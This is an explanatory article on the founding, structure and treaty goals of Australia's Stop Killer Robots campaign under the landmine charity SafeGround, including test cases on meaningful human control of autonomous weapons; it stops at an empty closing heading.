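# The founding and structure of Australia's Stop Killer Robots campaign under SafeGround

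## How a landmine network came to lead the Australian campaign

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing the exact target, time or place. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots" when they work without meaningful human control, the degree of human judgment over an attack that campaigners want a treaty to require. Stop Killer Robots is the global coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) seeking that treaty. It formed in October 2012, launched publicly in 2013 and now has more than 300 members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. SafeGround, a small volunteer-run Australian charity, has coordinated the coalition's work in Australia since early 2019. It began in the early 1990s as the Australian network of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

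### From a petition in Adelaide to SafeGround

The network's founder, Sister Patricia Pak Poy, was a Catholic nun and former school principal from Adelaide. She came across the landmine problem in Thailand, near the Cambodian border. Von der Borch (2017), in *A Path is Made by Walking it*, dates this to 1989, when Pak Poy was working with the Jesuit Refugee Service. Stranger (2016), in *A Petition of Lasting Significance*, dates it to a sabbatical in 1990. Over half a million refugees were returning to Cambodia after 13 years of civil war, and mines were killing and maiming many of them. Back in Adelaide, Pak Poy organised a petition that gathered 1,400 signatures over a few months in late 1991. John Scott, a federal MP, presented it to Parliament on 27 February 1992.

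Pak Poy then drew individuals and humanitarian organisations into a network, which worked closely with the international campaign that Jody Williams led from the United States. The network's starting date is unsettled. John Rodsted, a photographer and long-standing member, gives 1992, while the 1998 honours citation quoted in Pak Poy's obituary in The Southern Cross, Adelaide's Catholic newspaper, gives 1993. Both could be right, because the petition reached Parliament in 1992 and, according to SafeGround's *Our History*, a group of Australian NGOs raised money in 1993 for a coordinator to win over the government and build public support. Pak Poy took the post. The Parliament of Australia recorded her as National Coordinator, so the evidence for her role does not depend on SafeGround's own account.

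In 1995 the network launched a national petition for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. SafeGround reports that the petition had 219,000 signatures when government representatives received it, and that another 25,000 arrived before the end of the year. In December 1997 Australia signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of these mines. *A renowned anti landmine campaigner* (2026), an obituary in The Southern Cross, recounts that Pak Poy was present when the foreign minister, Alexander Downer, signed. SafeGround and the obituary both credit the network with an instrumental part in changing government policy, but both are sympathetic to the network, and neither explains why the government changed its position.

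The network had now achieved its founding aim. "At that point we could have ceased to exist," Rodsted wrote in SafeGround's *A Fresh Start for MiddleGround* (2021). Instead, its members began campaigning against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and lie in the ground much as mines do. Rodsted travelled to Lebanon straight after the 2006 war to photograph the damage these weapons had done, and SafeGround says the resulting photographs and reports helped the Norwegian government advance talks on a ban. Two other members of the network took part in the conferences that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008 and signed in Oslo that December.

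The group's name changed along with its work. Its legal name was International Campaign to Ban Landmines – Australian Network Inc, but members usually called it the Australian Network to Ban Landmines and later added cluster munitions to the title. It became SafeGround Inc in 2013, according to SafeGround's *Who We Are*. The new name echoed *In Search of Safe Ground*, the group's book about unexploded cluster munitions in eastern Cambodia. Rodsted called it a "strong but more neutral name" that let the group branch out. By 2019, the group had long since dropped "landmines" from its title, which would have looked odd at the head of a campaign about artificial intelligence.

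### The Nobel Peace Prize

SafeGround often presents itself as a Nobel laureate, reasoning that it is a co-recipient because it is a member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* announced that the 1997 Peace Prize would be awarded "in two equal parts" to the international campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams. Nobel Prize's official page, *Nobel Peace Prize 1997*, lists only those two as laureates.

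Two members of its National Committee, the volunteers who run the charity, also link themselves to the prize. SafeGround's page about its people describes Mette Eliseussen as a "co-laureate" and Rodsted as part of the team that won, which is closer to the facts. SafeGround can defensibly say that it belonged to a coalition that won half the prize. Its history page also misdates the award to 1999, the year the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force, although other SafeGround pages give the correct year.

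### January 2019

SafeGround announced its new cause in a short post on 28 January 2019. In *SafeGround joins Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Byrne (2019) reported the charity's "newly acquired membership" of the coalition and called for a treaty to prohibit the development and deployment of these weapons before they arrived. Matilda Byrne, a young researcher in international relations, had sat on SafeGround's committee since 2015. She promised a web page with updates and events, particularly Australian ones, but did not mention SafeGround taking a leading role.

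According to *Matilda Byrne*, a profile on SafeGround's website, the charity "launched and assumed leadership of the Australian efforts" at the beginning of 2019 and appointed Byrne coordinator. "Launched" probably refers to the Australian efforts rather than to SafeGround itself. That reading fits *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report that SafeGround published and Byrne edited. In it, Caldwell (2020) wrote that Australians had voiced concern for many years but that "a coordinated campaign presence began only in 2019", when SafeGround launched it.

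"Assumed leadership" is harder to reconcile with this, since it suggests that there was already something to lead. It is unclear from these accounts whether the coalition appointed SafeGround, SafeGround volunteered, or nobody else wanted the job.

The coalition's records at least confirm the timing. Nearly 100 campaigners met in Berlin on 22 and 23 March 2019. The participant list in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) marks only SafeGround as Australian and shows Byrne as its one delegate.

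### Australian efforts before SafeGround

Most of the earlier Australian activity on record involves one academic, Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney. Walsh helped organise an international open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. In November 2017, Walsh organised another, in which 122 Australian researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence asked the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, to make Australia the 20th country to call for a ban (UNSW 2017). SafeGround's *Fully autonomous weapons* quotes the foreign minister's reply that it was "premature to support a ban".

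Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Stop Killer Robots coalition from 2012 to 2021, invited Walsh to speak at the United Nations in Geneva the week after the letter came out. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the coalition's global coordinator, had also made the case to Australians for the broadcaster SBS in the months after the launch. *Stop killer robots before it's too late* urged governments to take up the issue while the technology was still advancing. The coalition had therefore reached Australia well before 2019, through Walsh and an overseas NGO.

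It is less clear whether the coalition had an Australian member organisation. SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025) names several, including Digital Rights Watch, Pax Christi Australia and the Medical Association for the Prevention of War. None of the Australian members it names appears on the coalition's membership list of October 2018. But that list could omit Australians who belonged through an international body. For example, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom told its national sections in *The Campaign to Fight Killer Robots* that they did not need to sign up separately because the league had already joined for all of them.

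The coalition grew from 68 NGOs in 29 countries in January 2017 to 100 in 54 countries at the end of 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021). Australia is not among the new countries the report names, but it names only 12 of the 25, so Australia could still be one of them.

Funding records are better evidence of whether another Australian group worked on the campaign before SafeGround. Between April 2018 and March 2019 the coalition's small grants programme, which pays for members' projects, supported work in 34 countries, including Australia. The coalition also paid for 29 campaigners from 22 countries, including Australia, to attend diplomatic meetings in 2018 and early 2019. It did not name the Australian recipients. SafeGround may have received the money in its first weeks as a member, since both periods run past January 2019. A grant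 from before that date would mean that somebody else in Australia was already running a project. Neither the coalition's report for 2018 nor SafeGround's own accounts name an Australian organisation that led the work before SafeGround.

### Why a landmine group took up killer robots

SafeGround works on two kinds of weapons, which it calls legacy and emerging. Legacy weapons, such as landmines, cluster munitions and other explosive remnants of war, keep killing and maiming civilians long after a war has ended. SafeGround sometimes includes nuclear weapons in this group. Emerging weapons are those whose technology is still developing, "notably autonomous weapons". Until 2019, nearly all of the charity's work was on legacy weapons.

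The group changed partly for organisational reasons. It had achieved its two main goals and needed new ones "to stay relevant and attract supporters and members", Rodsted wrote in SafeGround's newsletter. Byrne gave a moral reason in a podcast interview with Rodsted, transcribed as SafeGround's *Matilda Byrne on Australia's position on Killer Robots* (2025). Byrne argued that people can look back at the atomic bomb and Agent Orange and see weapons that nobody should have developed, and that, having learned this, they have a duty to stop the next one in time. Caldwell wanted Australia to "prevent such weapons from ever claiming a victim".

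SafeGround was also joining people it knew. Landmine campaigners had been prominent in the global coalition from the beginning. Human Rights Watch chairs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and two other organisations on the Stop Killer Robots steering committee, Mines Action Canada and the Egyptian group Protection, belong to the same movement. Williams, who shared the 1997 prize, spoke at the Berlin meeting. Joining the campaign against killer robots was an ordinary next step for a landmine group. Human Rights Watch's *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2018) dates the coalition's launch to April 2013, and SafeGround joined about six years later.

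A mine explodes when somebody steps on it and, as with a killer robot, no soldier decides at that moment who the victim will be. In SafeGround's *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020), an interview with Rodsted, Wareham said that an armed group that uses infrared sensors to set off an explosive device has in effect built an anti-personnel mine. On this view, the Mine Ban Treaty has already dealt with the "dumb end" of the problem. Caldwell added a legal parallel, citing mines and cluster munitions as weapons that states banned because they cannot tell civilians from combatants.

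The analogy with landmines is weakest on evidence of harm. When states banned landmines, the Norwegian Nobel Committee estimated that there were probably over one hundred million of them in the ground. Williams (1999) observed in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that the treaty was the first comprehensive ban on a conventional weapon "in widespread use". Pak Poy's campaigning began with injured refugees, and Rodsted spent decades photographing people hurt by mines and bombs. The campaign that SafeGround joined in 2019 had no such pictures. It sought a pre-emptive ban, and in 2020 Wareham still described fully autonomous weapons as an "unproven technology" and excluded existing systems from the proposed ban. Campaigners had to rely on expert letters like Walsh's, legal argument and opinion polls. A poll that the coalition commissioned in December 2018 found that 61% of respondents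 in 26 countries opposed the weapons.

The legal parallel has a similar gap, because armed forces argue that autonomous weapons would be precise, whereas nobody thinks a mine can recognise a child. Caldwell acknowledged the argument that a machine might hit the wrong person less often than a soldier does, but replied that a child in a war zone may pick up a gun, and that no programmer can give a machine the knowledge to see the difference. That prediction about technology, made in 2020, weakens as machines get better at interpreting a scene. Caldwell also argued that leaving the decision to kill to a machine violates human dignity even if the machine chooses correctly. This may well be the stronger argument, but it draws little on the case against landmines, which people wanted to ban because of whom they injured.

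Campaigners reply that the lack of victims is the reason to act. Wareham told Rodsted that the Mine Ban Treaty came only after hundreds of thousands of people had been killed or maimed, and that this was a chance to act before that happened. States set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons in advance under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework in Geneva. Wareham pointed out that armed forces still use lasers against equipment, but that nobody sees lasers designed to blind people permanently. States have also discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014.

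The laser ban shows that a ban can come before the casualties, although it had an easier target, weapons designed to cause one particular injury. Wareham described autonomous weapons as combining many technologies on many kinds of platform, with the absence of human control in common. States also agreed the laser ban in a forum that decides by consensus, and by 2020 Wareham doubted that they could still agree another ban there. If they failed, Wareham was prepared to negotiate elsewhere, as campaigners and sympathetic governments had done to get the landmine treaty.

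## The coordinator, the member groups and the allies

Stop Killer Robots is the name of both a global coalition and the work local groups do under its banner. In Australia, this makes it easy to confuse the coalition with SafeGround, and SafeGround with the campaign it coordinates. The differences determine who can speak for the campaign and who, if anyone, can give orders to its member groups.

### The coalition, the charity and the campaign

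The coalition had no legal form for most of its history. In 2018 its steering committee saw no "compelling need" to register it, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018), and Mines Action Canada, one of its founders, handled its money. The coalition incorporated as a Swiss association in 2023 but was inactive in that form until August 2025, when the association began operating from Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*.

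The steering committee is made up of member NGOs. It sets strategy and decides which organisations may join, while an executive director and a small staff do the daily work. Nine organisations sat on it at the end of 2025, and by October 2026 Stop Killer Robots listed twelve. None is Australian.

SafeGround is an incorporated charity. Its National Committee meets monthly by Skype or teleconference, does most of its daily business by email and holds a two-day residential conference each year to plan its campaigns. Sub-committees sometimes take on a particular issue, but the full committee makes the final decisions.

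The Australian campaign appears to have no legal form. Neither the Stop Killer Robots coalition nor SafeGround mentions a constitution, committee or bank account belonging to it. Matilda Byrne's usual byline is National Coordinator of the Australia Stop Killer Robots campaign, "based at SafeGround", which places the post inside the charity. The coalition counts the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its Sri Lankan counterpart as members, but its Australian member is SafeGround. The Australian campaign is best understood as work that SafeGround does, together with a loose network of organisations that share its aim.

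### What a member agrees to

Any NGO may apply to join the coalition, and membership is free. Under Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures*, a member must endorse the goal of a treaty, commit to working for it, and abide by a membership agreement and a code of conduct. The code requires members to treat people with respect and forbids harassment. Stop Killer Robots' *Code of Conduct* (2021) justifies these rules partly on the grounds that one member's behaviour affects the image of everyone working on humanitarian disarmament.

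The procedures do not specify how much work a member must do or list inactivity as a ground for expulsion. The rules are stricter for the steering committee, which under the 2018 terms could ask any of its members to step down for missing more than three meetings in a row. Ordinary members risk expulsion mainly for damaging the coalition by obstructing its work, using its logo to further their own interests, misspending its funds or abusing other members. The steering committee can also expel an organisation that fundamentally changes its position on fully autonomous weapons. A member can resign at any time by email.

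The procedures give a national coordinator no power over members. Staff process applications, and the steering committee decides on them and has sole discretion over expulsions. The closest thing to a national structure in the procedures is an invitation for new members to connect with others in their country or region. The 2018 terms describe a coordinator for the whole coalition, a treasurer and two sub-committees, but no national posts, although they allow the steering committee to create other positions.

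SafeGround can therefore recruit members, and its campaign page asked interested organisations to write to Byrne, but it cannot admit them, expel them or tell them what to do. If the Quakers in Canberra disagreed with SafeGround about how to lobby a minister, they could still lobby in their own way.

### Byrne's work as coordinator

Byrne began with small gatherings. In March 2019 supporters met in central Melbourne for a photo stunt and a session to share ideas. A panel at UNSW Sydney followed in April, then a roundtable for interested groups and companies in August and an event with Responsible AI Melbourne in October about what autonomous weapons meant for software developers. In February 2020 the campaign staged an action at Parliament House in Canberra.

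The pandemic moved this work online in 2020, the year the campaign produced its two most substantial works. On 27 August, SafeGround held a webinar to launch *Australia Out of the Loop*, which it described as the first report to examine autonomous weapons across several sectors of society from an Australian perspective. In it, Caldwell objected that the Department of Defence had not ruled out developing fully autonomous weapons. Although SafeGround published the report, it is written in the name of "the Australian Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

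The podcast, *Stay in Command*, is more of a joint effort. John Rodsted usually hosts, and Byrne was his guest in a 37-minute episode, *Matilda Byrne on Australia and Killer Robots* (Rodsted, 2020), released that September. Byrne hosted the interview about the technology with Lizzie Silver, a data scientist at the Melbourne AI company Silverpond (transcript in SafeGround, 2020). Other guests came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the British NGO Article 36 and Australians for War Powers Reform. In her episode, Mary Wareham directs listeners' attention to the military AI programmes of China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States rather than to the Terminator (*Stay In Command Transcripts*, SafeGround, 2025).

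Byrne also writes for people who already follow defence policy, often responding to officials' remarks, in outlets such as Declassified Australia and the website of the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Byrne (2021), in *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, quoted a remark from a roundtable at the Australian National University that there might be "broad comfort in the use of an ethical system" in future weapons. Byrne was troubled that this treated ethics as something to build into a machine, when the campaign wants a person to make the decision. SafeGround's 2025 briefing, *Australia and autonomous weapons*, is a shorter introduction for policymakers. It cites Australian projects such as Ghost Bat, an aircraft developed with Boeing, and Ghost Shark, a submarine developed with Anduril, as reasons for Australia to set clear limits.

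The campaign targets universities because they do some of the research. SafeGround notes that Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre, received $50 million in 2017 for its first seven years, and that collaboration between universities, arms companies and the Department of Defence has grown rapidly since. The campaign made a web page for students and held a live Instagram discussion about universities in August 2020. In April 2025 SafeGround published *Degrees of Defence*, on the ties between universities, the defence industry and research into autonomy. Byrne taught at RMIT University in Melbourne while studying there for a PhD.

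### Andrew Leigh's speech

The campaign has reached out to parliament mostly by asking supporters to write to their MPs. The best-known result of this outreach is a February 2021 speech to the House of Representatives by Andrew Leigh, a Labor MP, titled *Autonomous weapons systems are the modern landmines*. Leigh said Australia had taken a "somewhat opaque approach" to lethal autonomous weapons while working on autonomous systems of its own. He argued that governments should write rules on the assumption that the worst regimes will use a technology, citing the bans on poison gas and torture as examples.

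The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* presents the speech as SafeGround's achievement, listing it among the effects of the coalition's campaigning and placing it after "consistent engagement and outreach by Safeground". Byrne adds that Leigh acknowledged the campaign's work in Australia during the speech. If so, he knew about the campaign and it may have influenced him, though he might have spoken anyway. Neither account describes a meeting, a briefing or a request that led to the speech, and both come from organisations with an interest in taking credit for it.

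The coalition also slightly overstates Leigh's request when it reports that he called on the government to regulate the weapons. His argument clearly favoured rules, but in the passage Byrne quotes, he asked the government to "engage more fully" in the debate about regulation.

Two of Leigh's Labor colleagues, Josh Wilson and Maria Vamvakinou, also took an interest while the party was in opposition. SafeGround's *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (2021) cites a reply to Wilson in which Defence argued that autonomous weapons might save lives by reducing casualties and collateral damage. It also praises a speech that Vamvakinou gave on 23 November 2021. Labor took office in May 2022, but in 2025 SafeGround was still complaining that Australia saw no need for new international law.

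### Eliseussen, Wills and the Pacific

SafeGround's national coordinator is Mette Eliseussen, a Norwegian-born landmine campaigner who worked in Afghanistan for nearly seven years. She coordinates the whole charity, including its work on old munitions, while Byrne, whose title is similar, coordinates one campaign within it. SafeGround's *MiddleGround* (2024), an issue of the charity's magazine, already used the national coordinator title for Eliseussen in March 2024.

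Jeanne Wills coordinates SafeGround's Stop Killer Robots work with Pacific island states. She started at SafeGround as a research intern on a project for survivors of war and later joined the National Committee. The Pacific campaign began in September 2021 and faced an immediate obstacle because the main talks took place in Geneva under the CCW, to which only one Pacific island state, Nauru, belonged. In *Mobilising Pacific Voices on Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly* (2025), Eliseussen recounts that SafeGround turned to the General Assembly in New York on the advice of ICAN Australia, part of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Every Pacific island state in the UN has a vote there, and a majority can pass a resolution without consensus.

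SafeGround went to New York in 2023 and again in October 2024, when Wills joined the coalition's delegation to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Wills approached twelve Pacific states and held discussions with six of them. SafeGround wanted Pacific states to support the resolutions on autonomous weapons. Eight supported the first in November 2023, and eleven supported the second a year later, with only Nauru not voting.

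It is hard to tell how much of this was SafeGround's doing. The two resolutions won 164 and 161 votes in committee, so a Pacific state that voted yes was voting with most of the world. Formally supporting a treaty goes further than a yes vote, and by Eliseussen's account five Pacific states had done so: Fiji, Kiribati, Micronesia, Papua New Guinea and Samoa. Of these, only Fiji and Kiribati were among the six states that Wills spoke to at length in 2024, and both had already co-sponsored the 2023 resolution. SafeGround may have reached the other three earlier or through its written briefings. In September 2025 Nauru, Kiribati and Samoa joined a statement by 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations, which suggests Pacific interest has lasted.

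All three women appear to still hold their posts. SafeGround's homepage named Eliseussen as national coordinator in April 2026, and its page about its people listed Byrne and Wills in their roles in August 2026. These listings may be out of date, because SafeGround does not update the biographies often. Wills's still describes starting a law degree in 2024 as a future plan.

### The Australian members

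SafeGround's 2025 briefing names seven Australian members of the coalition, itself included. The other six come from the peace movement, the churches, medicine and digital rights:

- Digital Rights Watch works on privacy and surveillance, which links the campaign to arguments about data and AI outside war.
- The Independent and Peaceful Australia Network (IPAN) brings an interest in foreign policy and a network of peace groups.
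- The Medical Association for Prevention of War brings the authority of doctors and other health workers.
- Pax Christi Australia belongs to an international Catholic peace movement.
- Two regional meetings of the Quakers, one for Canberra and its region and one for Victoria, bring a long tradition of pacifism.

The coalition's member list, as of November 2025, includes IPAN, the medical association and both Quaker meetings. The coalition's annual reports and delegations confirm SafeGround's membership. The evidence for Digital Rights Watch and Pax Christi Australia is SafeGround's briefing, which is credible on this point because SafeGround, as coordinator, should know who the other members are.

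Of the member groups, IPAN has the most visible role in the campaign. Its national conference in Darwin in August 2019 included a workshop on autonomous weapons, and SafeGround's notice of the event already called IPAN a member. The campaign therefore had another Australian member within about seven months of SafeGround joining. The other events that SafeGround lists from 2019 to 2021 feature Byrne, academics and people from technology companies much more than representatives of the member groups. SafeGround has been the campaign's public face, though the members may have done more among their own supporters.

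### Allies who are not members

The coalition has members, academic partners such as university law clinics, and endorsers, who support the call for a treaty without joining. Individuals, companies, politicians and government officials can only be endorsers. The coalition does not use "ally" as a formal category.

Toby Walsh is therefore an ally rather than a member, although he had campaigned against the weapons for years before SafeGround took up the cause. He later appeared with Byrne at the Sydney panel in 2019 and in a webinar for the Raising Peace Festival in 2021. He could not join as an individual, but the 2018 terms encouraged experts like him to join the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists, lawyers and ethicists that is itself a member.

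The Australian Human Rights Commission is a more distant ally. SafeGround cites it as a supporter of an international prohibition, and in the commission's *Stopping Killer Robots*, the human rights commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The commission also raised the subject in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into Defence's annual report, summarised in *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024). It did both in its own name. As a public body, it could not join a coalition of NGOs, and its agreement with SafeGround does not show that the two work together.

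Human Rights Watch's Australian office is the hardest to classify. Its parent organisation helped found the coalition and sits on the steering committee, so the Sydney office is part of a member organisation. Yet SafeGround does not include it among the Australian members, while the coalition lists Human Rights Watch's French and Japanese branches separately under their countries. Any count of Australian members therefore depends on whether it includes the local branches of international organisations. On 4 June 2024 the Australian office hosted a public discussion with Wareham, which the ABC aired as *From landmines to killer robots* (2024). The same day, Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the Australian government to listen to Finlay and to civil society.

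The coalition's Parliamentary Pledge is open to any current member of a national, state or regional parliament. Signatories promise to support their governments in negotiating new law that "rejects the automation of killing". Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* lists 132 signatories in 17 countries, including Australia, as of March 2025, but does not name the Australians. Another 41 MPs signed during 2025, none of them from Australia. The coalition's reports don't show whether Leigh signed, so he is counted as an ally here because of his speech. The pledge is written for MPs whose governments are willing to negotiate. Australia's is not, so a Labor MP who signs is disagreeing with their own party's government.

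## The treaty the campaign wants

The Australian campaign asks for the same treaty as the global coalition. In its 2025 briefing, SafeGround reproduced the treaty pages of the coalition's guide, *Stopping Killer Robots*, and added its own argument for why Australia should agree. The treaty would have three elements:

- a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force
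- prohibitions on autonomous weapons systems that target people, and on those that nobody can use with meaningful human control
- positive obligations for all other autonomous weapons systems, meaning steps that states must take to keep them under meaningful human control

Unlike a prohibition, which bans a weapon however carefully an army uses it, the positive obligations are a form of regulation that lets an army keep a weapon on certain conditions. SafeGround wants those conditions to cover decision-making, technology and operations, but leaves the details to negotiators.

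### From a "ban treaty" to prohibition and regulation

When SafeGround joined the coalition in January 2019, Byrne called for a "ban treaty" that would prohibit the weapons pre-emptively. She still spoke of a ban in her podcast interview with Rodsted. According to SafeGround's transcript, she said that 30 countries had explicitly backed one in the UN talks and that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 countries, had also declared its support.

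By late 2021 SafeGround wanted Australia to support an instrument that would prohibit the two unacceptable kinds of system and "regulate other autonomous weapons". The 2025 briefing ends with a call for a treaty that "prohibits and regulates". Byrne (2024), in *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots*, asked for "specific prohibitions", but on the same page she still used the older term, describing SafeGround's 2020 report as urging Australia to back calls for a ban.

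The new wording would allow an army to keep some weapons that choose their own targets. The earlier call for a ban did not strictly rule this out, because it covered only "fully autonomous weapons", but it let campaigners avoid saying which autonomous weapons were acceptable.

The change also widened the proposed treaty, because the positive obligations would apply to every autonomous weapons system, including those already in service, which a pre-emptive ban would not have covered. The term "pre-emptive" was also becoming harder to defend. SafeGround's briefing opens with reports from Ukraine that both sides are using loitering munitions with autonomous functions.

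The two-part demand probably helps the campaign diplomatically, because its most influential supporters ask for much the same thing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) wants new binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

### How much control is "meaningful"

SafeGround considers human control meaningful when there is enough of it to reduce the operational and ethical hazards and to let people apply existing law in substance. This definition is nearly circular, because it amounts to requiring as much control as it takes to prevent the harm. It does not specify whether an operator must see the target, or how long before an attack a person may make the last decision.

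The proposed prohibitions show at least part of what SafeGround means by meaningful human control. It considers a system incapable of such control if nobody can limit where and for how long it operates, or if nobody can predict or understand what will make it attack.

Austria, one of the treaty's main supporters, gave a fuller list in a collection of government views published by the United Nations (2024). In Austria's view, users must understand how the weapon functions and assess the setting in which they will use it. They may then have to limit the duration and area of its use, the number of attacks and the types of target. An operator must also be able to judge the foreseeable effects on legal and moral grounds.

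None of this requires a person to approve each shot. A commander who switches on a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, knowing exactly what it will fire at, may have more control than an operator who clicks "yes" every twenty seconds to whatever the software suggests. The Australian Human Rights Commission addressed this kind of uncritical approval in evidence to a parliamentary subcommittee, whose findings appear in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The commission asked for an "informed human in the loop", someone who actively scrutinises the machine's output and knows that people tend to trust machines too much.

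### Four test cases

In 2024 the CCW's expert group provisionally described autonomous weapons in the usual way, as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The British NGO Article 36 welcomed this in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as broadly in line with Stop Killer Robots' own policy. If that description determines which weapons count, the three elements lead to fairly clear answers for some weapons and poor ones for others.

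The treaty would prohibit a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area looking for a target and then dives into it, if it used sensors to pick out people. The ban would apply even if the operator had confined the drone to one trench for five minutes and everybody in the trench was a soldier, because SafeGround objects to a machine sorting and attacking people as data. It is less clear how the treaty would treat weapons that target vehicles with people in or on them. A munition that recognises trucks will kill the driver, but SafeGround's wording suggests that the treaty would regulate this weapon rather than prohibit it, much as the Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Motorcycles are a harder case, because a sensor that recognises a moving motorcycle has more or less recognised its rider.

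If an operator picks out a particular tank on a screen and the same munition flies into it, a person has selected the target. The munition is then not acting as an autonomous weapons system, so the general obligation applies but neither prohibition does. In 2024 Human Rights Watch described the loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine as weapons whose operators still decided on the targets and supervised the attacks.

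It is less clear how specific the operator's choice has to be. An operator who picks "that tank" has plainly chosen a target, but one who picks "any tank in that wood" probably hasn't. The choice can also be out of date by the time the munition arrives, for example if the tank has since parked beside a school. A bigger problem is that the munition that seeks out people and the one that hits a chosen tank may be the same drone with a different software setting. The campaign wants to prohibit "systems", but its text leaves unclear whether a state could keep the drone if it promised never to use the forbidden setting.

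A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is an autonomous weapons system, because nobody selects the individual missile. But it does not target people, and the crew can switch it off and know what triggers it to fire. It would therefore fall under the positive obligations. People would have to exercise control beforehand by deciding when to activate the gun and what it may fire at, since they may have only seconds to react to a missile. The treaty would need to specify how much advance control is enough, particularly where a crewed aircraft might fly into range.

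The treaty SafeGround wants would prohibit any system whose location and duration "cannot be limited", even if it attacked only tanks. This wording does not cover a drone whose commander could have set a limit but chose not to. The commander would breach the general obligation, but the drone would remain legal. The text also sets no maximum, so a system limited to a thousand kilometres and a month would fall outside this prohibition.

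The ban on systems whose triggers nobody can predict or understand could be the broadest in the treaty. Engineers can test how often an image-recognition network identifies a tank correctly without being able to explain why it did so in a given case. The treaty might prohibit most weapons that use modern AI to recognise targets if "understood" means explained, but many of them would be allowed if it means tested until the results are predictable.

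### Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark

In its briefing, SafeGround describes the Ghost Bat aircraft and the Ghost Shark submarine as autonomous. That description doesn't establish that the treaty would prohibit them, and SafeGround doesn't claim that it would.

The treaty is about autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, not autonomy in movement. A Ghost Bat aircraft that flew itself to a battle and then waited for a person to choose a target would not be an autonomous weapons system. The Australian Human Rights Commission quotes a House of Lords committee that placed autonomy on a spectrum according to the level of human supervision. The Australian Army's framework has four levels, from "remote operated" to "autonomous", and one vehicle could work at different levels for different tasks.

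Even if either craft selected its own targets, the treaty would prohibit it only if it targeted people or could not operate under meaningful human control. A Ghost Shark that attacked warships within a set area would more likely fall under the positive obligations. It might still have trouble meeting them, because radio barely penetrates seawater and a submerged craft may be out of contact when circumstances change.

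### The Australian government's case

Australia's position has changed little since before SafeGround joined the campaign. In November 2018 its delegation told other governments that "the CCW is the appropriate forum for this discussion", according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. In 2023 it told the General Assembly that the time was "not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding instrument.

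The Department of Defence gave the parliamentary subcommittee its reasons, arguing that existing international law already regulates how states develop, acquire and use autonomous weapons. The main part of that law is international humanitarian law, or the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to take precautions. Defence applies it through legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, after which the British NGO is named. It reviews every new or materially modified weapon before acquiring and using it, and undertakes not to deploy any weapon it cannot use lawfully.

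Defence calls the wider arrangement a "system of controls". Australia presented the idea to the CCW in a 2019 working paper, which Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists as *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Sanders (2024), a legal scholar and former Australian Army legal officer, compares the system with the controls on an ordinary rifle. Before a soldier fires, the government has decided to buy that rifle, engineers have tested it, lawyers have reviewed it, instructors have trained the soldier and commanders have issued rules for its use. The Australian system has nine such stages, from the government's strategic priorities to an evaluation after the action.

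If control builds up over all these stages, it need not come at the moment of attack. Sanders concludes that, with the right design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous system could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. If a machine could not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, its programmers or commanders could block it from making strikes that require that judgment.

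Australia also joined its allies Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The same six governments followed this with *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which read much like a treaty, although under the last article the draft creates no legal obligation. Under the other articles, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Developers must ensure that a weapon's effects can be anticipated and controlled as the circumstances require, and should consider limits on targets, duration and area.

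The draft articles and the campaign's treaty agree on more of the four test cases than their sponsors' rhetoric suggests. Both would allow the ship's gun and the strike on the chosen tank. Both would prohibit an unlimited system if nobody could control its effects, although the six governments treat limits on area and duration as precautions to consider, not as a condition of legality. They differ on the munition that hunts people, which the campaign would prohibit in all cases and the draft articles would allow if it attacked only lawful targets and did so reliably enough.

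### What the two sides disagree about

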